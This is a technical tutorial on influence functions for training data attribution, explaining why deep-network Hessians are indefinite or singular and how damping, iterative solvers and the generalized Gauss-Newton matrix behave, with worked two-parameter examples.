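# Gauss-Newton and Fisher Matrices in Place of the Hessian in Influence Functions

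## What does an influence estimate compute, and where does the Hessian enter?

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example were removed or given more or less weight, without retraining the model. They come from robust statistics, which studies how much a few data points can change a result. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces the idea to Jaeckel's "infinitesimal jackknife" of 1972 and Hampel's work of 1974, with a precursor by von Mises in the 1940s. The early problems were small, such as the one Cook and Weisberg worked on in 1980, which had 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning, using it to explain the predictions of image classifiers and to find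 mislabelled emails in a spam dataset. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The influence formula contains the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives. For deep networks, researchers nearly always replace the Hessian with another matrix. The possible effects of this replacement depend on where the Hessian comes from and what its inverse does.

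### The training loss and its derivatives

Take N training examples, each an input x with a label y. A network with p adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, turns x into outputs f(θ, x). In a classifier the outputs are the logits, one unnormalised score per class. A loss function L(f(θ, x), y) measures how badly the outputs fit the label, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

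C(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ)

Let θ⋆ be the parameters at the minimum of C, L_m(θ) the loss on one training example m, and L_q(θ) the loss on a query q, the case whose prediction we want to explain.

The gradient of a loss is the vector of its p partial derivatives, one per parameter. We write g_m and g_q for the gradients of L_m and L_q at θ⋆. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, so the gradient of a loss is J-transpose times the vector of that loss's derivatives with respect to the outputs. The Hessian H is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of C, which describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters move.

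Because H is symmetric, it has p perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions in parameter space along which H acts as multiplication by a number, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the training loss along its direction. The loss rises steeply on either side of the minimum when the eigenvalue is large, and barely changes when it is near zero, even if the parameters move a long way.

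### From removing an example to a formula

An example is either in the training set or out of it, which leaves nothing to differentiate. The way round this is to let the example's weight vary smoothly. Downweighting example m by an amount ε gives the response function

r(ε) = the θ that minimises C(θ) − ε L_m(θ)

At ε = 0, r(ε) is θ⋆. At ε = 1/N, example m's term cancels, so r(1/N) is the minimum for the dataset without that example. An influence estimate uses the slope of r at ε = 0 to extrapolate linearly to ε = 1/N. The derivation has four steps.

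1. **Stationarity.** At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε: ∇C(r(ε)) − ε ∇L_m(r(ε)) = 0.
2. **Differentiation in ε.** Both terms depend on ε through r(ε), and the second also depends on it directly. At ε = 0 what remains is H · r′(0) − g_m = 0. This is where the Hessian enters, as the derivative of the training gradient along the path.
3. **Solving for the parameter change.** Multiplying by the inverse gives r′(0) = H⁻¹ g_m. Removing the example therefore moves the parameters by about (1/N) H⁻¹ g_m.
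4. **The chain rule.** A small move changes the query loss by the query gradient times that move, so

change in L_q on removing m ≈ (1/N) g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_m

With this sign convention, a positive value means removing the example raises the query loss, so the example was helping. Koh and Liang report the derivative for upweighting, which has the opposite sign, and many papers drop the constant 1/N. To first order, adding a second copy of an example changes the query loss by the same amount as removing it, but in the opposite direction.

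If a_k and b_k are the components of g_q and g_m along the k-th eigenvector, and μ_k is its eigenvalue, the estimate is (1/N) Σ a_k b_k / μ_k. Dividing by μ_k gives little weight to directions in which the training loss curves sharply and a lot of weight to directions in which it is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe the matrix as measuring the resistance of the other training points, since removing one example cannot move the parameters far in a direction that would raise the loss on the others.

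They also tried leaving out the inverse Hessian, on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the test image's label then counted as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either. With the inverse Hessian included, many training images of the same digit as the test image counted as harmful. Including the inverse Hessian can therefore change the sign of an attribution, at least compared with using no matrix.

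### What the derivation assumes

Koh and Liang assume that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, that its Hessian is positive definite (all eigenvalues above zero), and that the trained parameters minimize the loss. The first of the four steps requires a converged model, since otherwise the gradient at the trained parameters is not zero. The second requires a unique minimum, or at least one definite minimum to follow as ε changes. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) add in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training must find this minimum. The third step requires an invertible Hessian.

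Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets all these conditions. Neural networks usually do not, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*, because people rarely train them to convergence and their Hessians are often singular or have negative eigenvalues. The four-step derivation then no longer explains what the estimate means, but the formula may still be meaningful. Mlodozeniec and colleagues recover it, under other assumptions, which do not include convexity, as a long-training limit of unrolled differentiation, a method that differentiates through every update of a training run.

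Even when every assumption holds, the estimate is only a linear extrapolation. Suppose the model is a single number θ with loss ½(θ − y)², so that θ⋆ is the mean of the labels and H = 1. The formula predicts that removing y_m shifts the mean by (θ⋆ − y_m)/N. The true shift is slightly larger, (θ⋆ − y_m)/(N − 1). The formula underestimates it because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, including the removed example's contribution. Subtracting that contribution before inverting the Hessian gives a "Newton step", which is exact here and for any quadratic loss.

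The same bias can be much larger in less trivial problems. Rubinstein and Hopkins report that influence functions capture the qualitative effect of a removal but often significantly underestimate its size, especially in models with many parameters. They study logistic regression on n random Gaussian inputs with d features, where d is well below √n. For the removal of one example, they prove that the typical error of a Newton step scales as d/n², and that the typical gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate scales as d^{3/2}/n², both up to logarithmic factors. The influence estimate's error is therefore larger than the Newton step's by a factor of roughly √d.

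Researchers still prefer the influence formula at scale because it reuses one inverse Hessian for every set of removed examples, while a Newton step needs a new inverse for each set. The formula is also additive, so the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members.

### Applying the inverse without forming it

A network with a million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. For N training examples and p parameters, computing and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of Np² + p³ operations. However, the influence formula requires only the product of the inverse Hessian with a vector, not the inverse itself.

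If we first compute v = H⁻¹ g_q for the query and then take the dot product of v with each training example's gradient, we only need to do the hard part, computing v, once per query, however many training examples there are. Grosse and colleagues count this ordering among the main computational advantages over retraining.

To find v, Koh and Liang rely on the fact that software can compute the product of a Hessian with any vector at about the cost of a gradient, without ever writing the matrix down. Solving H v = g_q is the same as minimising ½ vᵀHv − g_qᵀv, which the conjugate gradient method does with nothing but such products. Their faster alternative, an algorithm that later papers call LiSSA, starts from v₀ = g_q and repeats

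v_j = g_q + (I − H̃) v_{j−1}

where H̃ is the Hessian on one randomly drawn example or a small batch, and I is the identity matrix. If the loss is scaled so that the eigenvalues of H lie between 0 and 1, the repetition settles around H⁻¹ g_q. Directions with small eigenvalues settle slowly, and accurate results often take thousands of rounds.

Damping changes the matrix before the inversion. It replaces H with H + λI, where λ is a positive number, and the estimate becomes

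(1/N) g_qᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ g_m

Damping adds λ to every eigenvalue μ, so the multiplier for each direction becomes 1/(μ + λ). With λ = 0.01, the multiplier for a direction of curvature 1 falls only from 1 to 0.99, while for a direction of curvature 0.0001 it falls from 10,000 to 99. Damping therefore limits the weight of flat directions, and a large enough λ also makes negative eigenvalues positive. If λ is far larger than every eigenvalue, the estimate becomes roughly proportional to a plain dot product of gradients, and the choice of matrix hardly matters.

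*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that damping corresponds to adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ⋆‖², a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, to the downweighted objective. The damped formula therefore estimates a smaller change in the parameters than full retraining would produce, so λ affects what the formula estimates as well as helping numerically.

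### Two ways to check an estimate by retraining

Leave-one-out retraining tests an influence estimate directly by training the model again without example m and comparing the actual change in query loss with the predicted change. Koh and Liang did this for a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. For the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, the predicted and actual changes matched closely.

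They then tried a convolutional network of 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 training steps, with λ = 0.01, and found a correlation of 0.86. This result is weaker support than it looks because the network was tiny, the test covered only the 100 most influential points, and each retraining started from the trained parameters and ran for 30,000 steps. Bae and colleagues later found that, for many networks, the estimates agreed poorly with the results of retraining from scratch. They argued that the estimates approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

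Leave-one-out retraining is also noisy. Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress that two runs on identical data give different models because the initial parameters and batch order are random. This noise can easily be much larger than the effect of a single example.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well an attribution method predicts the effect of removing many examples at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *TRAK* to compare attribution methods of any kind. One draws M random subsets of the training data, all of equal size, trains a model on each, and records each model's output for a query. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the M predictions and the M recorded outputs, averaged over queries. A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, and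 0 means its ranking is uncorrelated with the actual ranking.

This requires training many models, 100 to 500 according to *TRAK*. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes a typical protocol with 100 subsets, several training runs per subset with different random seeds, and up to 2,000 queries.

Averaging over seeds reduces the noise, but the remaining noise pulls the score towards zero. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) quantifies this effect for Pearson correlation. With s seeds per subset, the measured correlation is the noise-free correlation divided by √(1 + ν/s), where ν is the ratio of the variance from training randomness to the variance from the choice of subset.

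For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the estimated ν is 3.43 for the median query. With the usual five seeds, even perfect predictions would score only about 0.77. For the two language tasks, ν is 0.19 and 0.39, and perfect predictions would score above 0.95. An LDS of 0.4 on one task may therefore be a better result than 0.5 on another. Comparing two curvature matrices on the same retrained models is safer, because the noise shrinks both scores by the same factor.

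The LDS also doesn't measure the scale of the predictions, because any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves a rank correlation unchanged. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes this limitation. Doubling a curvature matrix halves every influence estimate but doesn't change the LDS. A substitute for the Hessian can therefore have the wrong overall scale and still score well, which is harmless for finding the most influential examples but not for predicting how much a loss will change.

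### The three substitutes

"Curvature matrix" is a convenient name for whatever stands in the Hessian's place in the formula, the Hessian included. It is not obvious that a closer copy of the Hessian gives better attributions, as Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, point out, because the derivation holds only in a restricted setting to begin with. Three candidates dominate:

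- The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN matrix, G) is the average over training examples of J-transpose times the output Hessian times J, where the output Hessian holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs.
- The Fisher information matrix (the Fisher, F) is the average outer product of log-likelihood gradients, each gradient times its own transpose, with labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions.
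- The empirical Fisher (EF) is the same average of outer products, computed with the labels observed in the training data.

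## Why can the Hessian of a deep network not simply be inverted?

Inverting the Hessian gives a sensible influence estimate only if the gradient of the training loss is zero and every eigenvalue is well above zero. Deep networks usually meet neither condition. Even a network with two parameters can show how the estimate then goes wrong.

### A network with two parameters

Let the output be f = a·b·x and the loss ½(abx − y)². There is one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, and training has got as far as a = b = 0.5. The output is then 0.25 instead of 1, and the loss is 0.281. The gradient is −0.375 (1, 1). The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 off it:

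H = [ 0.25, −0.5 ; −0.5, 0.25 ]

Its eigenvalues are 0.75 along the direction (1, −1) and −0.25 along (1, 1). The gradient lies entirely in the negative direction.

When the example itself is the query, its influence on its own loss is gᵀH⁻¹g = 0.28125 / (−0.25) = −1.125. Under the sign convention used so far, this means that removing the example would lower its own loss by 1.125. That is impossible, because the loss is only 0.281 and a squared error cannot fall below zero.

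An indefinite Hessian, which has both positive and negative eigenvalues, can give an influence estimate the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Suppose θ⋆ minimises the training loss C, and θ′ minimises C − εL_m, which downweights example m by some positive ε. Then C(θ′) − εL_m(θ′) is at most C(θ⋆) − εL_m(θ⋆), while C(θ′) is at least C(θ⋆). Both can hold only if L_m(θ′) is at least L_m(θ⋆), so downweighting an example can never lower its own loss. The influence formula agrees with this whenever its matrix M is positive definite, because gᵀM⁻¹g is then positive for every nonzero gradient g. If M is indefinite, gᵀM⁻¹g can be negative, and the formula then predicts that downweighting the example lowers its loss.

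### Parameters short of a minimum

The proof assumes that the parameters are at a minimum, but a = b = 0.5 is not one. Gradient descent would keep raising both parameters towards 1 even if no data were removed. Bae and colleagues point out that when we retrain from parameters that have not converged, much of the change comes from the extra training rather than from removing the example.

The estimate also becomes very sensitive to when training stops. If a and b both equal t, the eigenvalues are 3t² − 1 along (1, 1) and 1 − t² along (1, −1). The example's estimated influence on its own loss goes from −3.2 at t = 0.55 to +3.7 at t = 0.6, although the network itself does not change dramatically. In between, near t = 0.577, the first eigenvalue passes through zero and the estimate is infinite.

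Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the reweighted minimum need not move smoothly with ε when the loss is non-convex. The derivative that influence functions estimate may therefore not exist.

### Flat directions at a minimum

Longer training removes the negative eigenvalue in the toy network, but the Hessian still has no inverse. At a = b = 1 its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The second is zero because every pair with ab = 1 fits the example perfectly, so the minima form a curve along which the loss is flat. *RelatIF* (2020), a paper on a variant of influence functions, describes the Hessian as positive definite at a local minimum, which is slightly too strong because a minimum only rules out negative eigenvalues.

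In the toy network, the flat direction is harmless because at a = b = 1 the gradient for any input lies along (1, 1) and has no component along (1, −1). In a larger network, however, a query can depend on directions in which the training loss is almost flat. The inverse then magnifies small errors. For example, if we know an eigenvalue of 0.0001 only to within 0.0002, its multiplier in the inverse could be about 3,300 or −10,000.

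### What damping can and cannot repair

In the toy network at a = b = 0.5, damping has the following effect:

| Damping λ | Multiplier along (1, 1) | Multiplier along (1, −1) | Influence of the example on its own loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.33 | −1.125 |
| 0.1 | −6.67 | 1.18 | −1.875 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.95 | 5.625 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.375 |

A damping of 0.1 makes the problem worse because it moves the negative eigenvalue from −0.25 to −0.15, closer to zero. A damping of exactly 0.25 makes the invertible matrix singular. The sign is correct only when λ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. Even then, λ = 0.3 gives an influence of 5.625, twenty times the example's current loss, because the damped eigenvalue is only 0.05. At λ = 1 the influence is plausible, but the multiplier along (1, −1), where the Hessian needed no damping, has fallen by more than half.

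Klochkov and Liu (2024) argue in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* that the Hessian can still be degenerate after damping, because its negative eigenvalues are "not necessarily small". Papers on influence functions often present damping as a way to make the Hessian invertible. Koh and Liang's λ of 0.01 for their convolutional network is safe only if no eigenvalue lies below −0.01, and checking this requires measuring the eigenvalues.

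How much curvature information is lost by adding enough damping depends on the rest of the spectrum. If the most negative eigenvalue is a tenth the size of the largest positive one, λ has to be more than a tenth of the largest eigenvalue. Every direction whose curvature is much smaller than λ in magnitude then gets nearly the same multiplier, about 1/λ. The raw Hessian can still score well in some tests with this much damping, but most of the curvature information is gone.

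### Measured spectra of trained networks

The first direct measurements used networks small enough for the Hessian to be computed exactly. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) computed it for networks with one hidden layer, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, and found it "extremely singular" after convergence. Adding hidden units only produced more eigenvalues near zero. A follow-up, *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), found that some negative eigenvalues remained after training, though orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones.

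Larger image classifiers have similar Hessian spectra. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) examined VGG11, a network with 28 million parameters. Most eigenvalues clustered around zero, with roughly as many large outliers as classes. Some eigenvalues were still negative after hundreds of epochs with a carefully tuned learning rate. In *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) found that the eigenvalues of well-trained networks fall off as a power law.

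In language models, the largest eigenvalue is far larger than a typical one. Klochkov and Liu measured this gap for the GGN matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues to cancel positive ones in the mean. The largest eigenvalue is about 780 and the mean about 0.000009 for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, compared with about 5,600 and 0.00008 for Mistral 7B.

The most detailed spectrum of the Hessian itself comes from *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and ran 1,200 steps of the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates eigenvalues from Hessian-vector products. This can resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. They found negative eigenvalues in both the raw Hessian and the preconditioned Hessian, which includes the Adam optimiser's rescaling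 of each parameter. In the preconditioned Hessian, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and significantly larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors were almost entirely in one type of layer, and the researchers suspect the cause is neurons that have nearly stopped responding.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined far more models, with over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs and model sizes from 43 million to 787 million parameters. Negative curvature persisted across the runs, but after warm-up it was less than a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature. Their matrix is also preconditioned, with the weight decay added to it. Preconditioning cannot change the number of negative eigenvalues, and weight decay only raises eigenvalues, so a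 negative eigenvalue in their matrix implies one in the raw Hessian. The one-tenth limit, however, need not hold for the raw Hessian.

The two studies report different sizes for the negative eigenvalues of the preconditioned matrix. Meterez and colleagues trained without weight decay, which may account for part of the difference. The search method may account for more of it, because Cai and colleagues start their search from the optimiser's momentum, which would have almost no component along neurons that receive almost no gradient. For influence functions, the difference in size matters less than the fact that both studies found negative eigenvalues.

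The evidence is thin at the largest scale. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, report "extremely large negative eigenvalues" for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They could run only 10 Lanczos steps, and they used the public WikiText-2 dataset because they did not know what OpenAI had trained on. The influence formula needs the Hessian of the training loss, and a model may not be near a minimum of the loss on other text. They call their plot only indicative.

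Some networks do lose their negative eigenvalues. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), a small model had a largest eigenvalue of about 2.8 and a smallest of about −0.005 while its loss was stuck on a plateau. After convergence the smallest was positive, at about 0.0001, but an undamped inverse would still multiply any component along that direction by about 10,000. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) found no negative eigenvalues in models fine-tuned on one choice of training data, and an average of three to four with two others. The test covered only 24 directions in parameter space, so it could easily have missed some negative eigenvalues.

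How far a network has trained seems to explain some of this variation. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) found that the sum of the negative eigenvalues grows linearly with the remaining training loss. Language models finish pretraining with a substantial loss, which suggests that they keep their negative curvature.

The negative end is also the hardest part of the spectrum to measure. When *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method* (2019) compared 16 digit classifiers that differed only in their initial weights, the largest eigenvalues were stable, but the smallest ones and the number below zero changed dramatically. Cai and colleagues explain that estimates from a single mini-batch are also biased, because the smallest eigenvalue of a batch's Hessian is on average lower than that of the full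 Hessian. In their tests, the most negative directions of different batches were nearly perpendicular. A single-batch estimate therefore mostly reflects the batch, and can make the negative curvature look larger than it is.

### Iterative solvers on an indefinite matrix

Conjugate gradients and LiSSA run into the same problems because both minimize the quadratic ½vᵀHv − gᵀv. If H is positive definite, the minimum is at H⁻¹g. If H has even one negative eigenvalue, the quadratic decreases without limit in some direction, so it has no minimum, although its gradient is still zero at H⁻¹g. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) notes that conjugate gradients need a positive definite matrix and that the Hessians of deep networks are not positive definite. Bae and colleagues describe both solvers only for a damped Hessian that is positive definite.

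Conjugate gradients chooses a direction p in each round and moves along it by rᵀr / pᵀHp, where r is the remaining error g − Hv. With a positive definite matrix the denominator is always positive, every round lowers the quadratic, and stopping early gives a usable approximation. With an indefinite matrix the denominator can have either sign:

- In the toy network, starting from v = 0, the first direction is the gradient itself and the step length is −4. The method lands exactly on H⁻¹g after one round and returns the influence of −1.125, with no sign that anything is wrong.
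- For a query gradient whose component along (1, 1) is √3 times its component along (1, −1), the denominator is zero. The method breaks down even though H is invertible.
- Near that ratio the steps are finite but huge, so the result of an early stop can be almost anything.

LiSSA fails differently. It applies the Neumann series I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + … to g, and this series can diverge. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives the convergence condition that I − H must have norm below 1. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue μ, each term is 1 − μ times the one before, so the terms shrink if μ is between 0 and 1. If μ is −0.25, each term is 1.25 times the last and the sum grows without limit.

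In the toy network, LiSSA's estimate of the example's influence on its own loss is about 12 after 10 rounds and about 7 billion after 100, while the exact inverse gives −1.125. The truncated sum correctly comes out positive, because a sum of powers of 1 − μ is positive whenever μ is below 1. But it gives the most weight to the directions with the most negative curvature, and its size depends on the number of rounds. A short run can therefore produce reasonable-looking scores that have little to do with H⁻¹.

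Scaling down the loss, the standard fix when LiSSA diverges, does not help when the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that LiSSA's updates are identical to stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic. Cai and colleagues show that gradient descent with step size η multiplies the component along an eigenvector with negative eigenvalue μ by 1 + η|μ| at every step, so a smaller step only delays the divergence. Suppose we scale the largest eigenvalue to 1 and run 5,000 rounds, the depth that Bae and colleagues used for several networks. The component then grows by a factor of about 150 if its eigenvalue is −0.001, and by about 4 × 10²¹ if it is −0.01.

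LiSSA needs a large enough batch as well as a positive definite matrix, because each round uses the curvature of a random batch. Klochkov and Liu prove that the iteration converges only if the batch is large enough, and they derive a simple rule for its size from the trace and the largest eigenvalue. For Mistral 7B with λ = 5, the rule requires at least 200 tokens per batch and 2,000 rounds, which is computationally feasible. They expect the rule to hold only for the GGN matrix, not for the raw Hessian.

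Heo and colleagues handle these problems in the usual way. They derive their estimator using the Hessian, which they assume is nonsingular, and then compute the estimator with a damped GGN matrix "to ensure invertibility". In the toy network, the GGN matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, so damping with any positive λ makes it invertible.

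## What does the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix keep of the Hessian, and what does it drop?

To compute a training loss, the network turns the parameters into outputs, and the loss function turns those outputs into a number. Either stage can be curved, and the Hessian combines the curvature of both. The GGN matrix keeps the curvature of the loss function and drops that of the network. For the usual losses, only the dropped part can give the Hessian negative eigenvalues.

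### Splitting the Hessian with the chain rule

Least squares with a single output is the simplest case. The loss on example i is ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)², where fᵢ is short for f(θ, xᵢ). If eᵢ = fᵢ − yᵢ is the prediction error, the gradient of the training loss is (1/N) Σ eᵢ ∇fᵢ. Both eᵢ and ∇fᵢ depend on the parameters, so differentiating again with the product rule gives two sums:

H = (1/N) Σ ∇fᵢ ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/N) Σ eᵢ ∇²fᵢ

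The first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which needs only first derivatives of the network. The second contains the network's second derivatives, each weighted by the error on that example. The classical Gauss-Newton algorithm for nonlinear least squares leaves out the second sum. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, note that this approximation is accurate when the errors are small and exact when the model fits the data perfectly.

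Schraudolph (2002), in *Fast Curvature Matrix-Vector Products for Second-Order Gradient Descent*, extended the idea to any loss that is convex in the outputs. For a network with K outputs, let uᵢ be the output gradient, the vector of K first derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and let Aᵢ be the output Hessian. The gradient of the loss on example i is Jᵢᵀuᵢ. When we differentiate this again, uᵢ changes at the rate AᵢJᵢ, because it depends on the parameters only through the outputs, and Jᵢ changes through the second derivatives of the outputs. The result is

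H = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ + (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ uᵢₖ ∇²fᵢₖ = G + R

where fᵢₖ is the k-th output on example i. G is the GGN matrix and R is the residual term. In least squares, Aᵢ is 1 and uᵢ is the error eᵢ, which gives back the earlier formula.

Classifiers and language models usually train with softmax cross-entropy. The softmax turns the logits z into probabilities pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the loss is −log p_y, which equals −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its first derivatives are u = p − 1_y, where 1_y is the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Its second derivatives are

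A = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The label does not appear in the output Hessian because it enters the loss only through the linear term −z_y. The output Hessian of squared error is the identity, so it does not contain the label either. With either loss, the training labels affect G only through the trained parameters, which is also why G equals the Fisher.

G is positive semidefinite because the loss is convex in the outputs. For any direction v, vᵀGv = (1/N) Σ (Jᵢv)ᵀAᵢ(Jᵢv). Convexity means that no Aᵢ has a negative eigenvalue, so no term in the sum is negative.

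For softmax cross-entropy, if w = Jᵢv is the rate at which the logits change along v, then wᵀAᵢw = Σ pₖwₖ² − (Σ pₖwₖ)², which is the variance of wₖ when we draw the class k from the model's predictions. G therefore has zero curvature along v only if a small move along v shifts all the logits of each training example by the same amount, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

Unlike G, R is not guaranteed to be positive semidefinite, and *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* attributes all the Hessian's negative eigenvalues to R. If v is a unit eigenvector of H with eigenvalue μ, then μ = vᵀGv + vᵀRv. Since vᵀGv is nonnegative, vᵀRv is at most μ. So if H has an eigenvalue of −0.25, R has an eigenvalue of −0.25 or lower.

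### The toy network again

The two-parameter network with output abx, one training example x = 1, y = 1, and parameters a = b = 0.5 shows both parts. Its Jacobian is (b, a) = (0.5, 0.5) and its output Hessian is 1, so every entry of G is 0.25. The output gradient is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The second derivatives of ab are 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Therefore

G = [ 0.25, 0.25 ; 0.25, 0.25 ] and R = [ 0, −0.75 ; −0.75, 0 ]

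which add up to the Hessian computed earlier.

| Direction | Curvature in G | Curvature in R | Curvature in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

R produces both the negative eigenvalue along (1, 1) and all of the positive curvature along (1, −1), so dropping it removes both. Because R can add positive curvature, G is not an upper bound on the Hessian, as Martens (2014) warns in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*.

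With G and a damping of λ = 0.1, the example's influence on its own loss is 0.28125 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.469. The Hessian gave −1.875 with the same damping. As λ rises to 0.3 and then 1, the estimate from G falls to 0.352 and 0.188, without the jump the Hessian's estimate makes.

Using G also removes the extreme sensitivity to the stopping point. With a = b = t and very light damping, the example's estimated influence on its own loss is (1 − t²)². This falls only from 0.49 at t = 0.55 to 0.41 at t = 0.6, while the Hessian's estimate changes sign over the same range. At a = b = 1 the error is zero, so R is zero and H = G.

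G is also the exact Hessian, at the current parameters θ⋆, of the loss we get by replacing the network with its linear approximation f(θ⋆) + J(θ − θ⋆) and leaving the loss function unchanged. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) call this partial linearization in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*.

In the toy network, the tangent is 0.25 + 0.5(Δa + Δb), where Δa and Δb are the changes in a and b. If a rises by s and b falls by s, the tangent doesn't change, so G has no curvature in that direction. But the real output falls to 0.25 − s², further from the label, so the real loss rises. If both parameters rise by s, the real output increases faster than the tangent, and the loss falls at an accelerating rate, so H has negative curvature along (1, 1).

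Dangel and colleagues also work through the Rosenbrock function, (1 − x₁)² + α(x₂ − x₁²)² with α > 0, a standard test problem for optimisers. If we treat it as a sum of two squared errors, its Hessian and its GGN matrix differ in a single entry, by 4α(x₁² − x₂). This difference is zero on the curve x₂ = x₁², although the function reaches its minimum only at (1, 1). The error 1 − x₁ can be large on that curve, but it is linear in x₁ and so contributes nothing to R. Similarly, a network's error on an example contributes to R only if its output on that example is nonlinear in the parameters.

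### Where the loss function begins

The boundary between the network and the loss function is partly a convention, and G depends on it. In an extreme case from Kunstner and colleagues, we treat the parameters as the "outputs" and move the whole network into the loss function. The inner function is then linear, so R is zero and G equals H. But the outer function is no longer convex for a neural network, so G can have negative eigenvalues.

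Two choices can also give different matrices that are both positive semidefinite. This can happen with a binary classifier whose single logit z is linear in the parameters, as in logistic regression. Suppose an example has label 1 and the model assigns that label probability p.

- **Boundary at the logit.** The loss is log(1 + exp(−z)), with second derivative p(1 − p). The logit is linear, so R = 0 and G is exact.
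- **Boundary at the probability.** The loss is −log p, which is convex in p, with second derivative 1/p². The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the curvature that G assigns to the logit is (1 − p)².

At p = 0.5 both choices give 0.25. At p = 0.9 they give 0.09 and 0.01, and at p = 0.1 they give 0.09 and 0.81. The second choice puts the curvature of the sigmoid (the function that turns z into p) in R, which the Gauss-Newton matrix drops. For this example, the second choice gives the same value as the empirical Fisher.

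Martens attributes to Schraudolph the advice to put as much of the computation as possible into the loss function while keeping the loss convex, because G reproduces the loss function's curvature exactly. In practice, the final softmax or sigmoid therefore belongs to the loss. In papers, "the Gauss-Newton matrix" of a classifier normally refers to the one that treats the logits as the network's output.

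### When is R small?

Hong and colleagues list three situations in which replacing H by G loses little: the model predicts the training examples almost perfectly, the network is very wide, or the activations are piecewise linear. Each has a qualification that matters for influence functions.

**Small output gradients.** R is a weighted sum of the second-derivative matrices of the outputs. Let β be a number that none of these matrices exceeds in spectral norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue. The triangle inequality then gives

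‖R‖ ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ |uᵢₖ| ‖∇²fᵢₖ‖ ≤ β (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ |uᵢₖ|

In the toy network, β is 1 and the output gradient is −0.75, so the bound is 0.75, which equals the norm of R. Kunstner and colleagues state a similar bound with the left side squared, but the bound follows from the triangle inequality without the square. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) gives the unsquared version for least squares.

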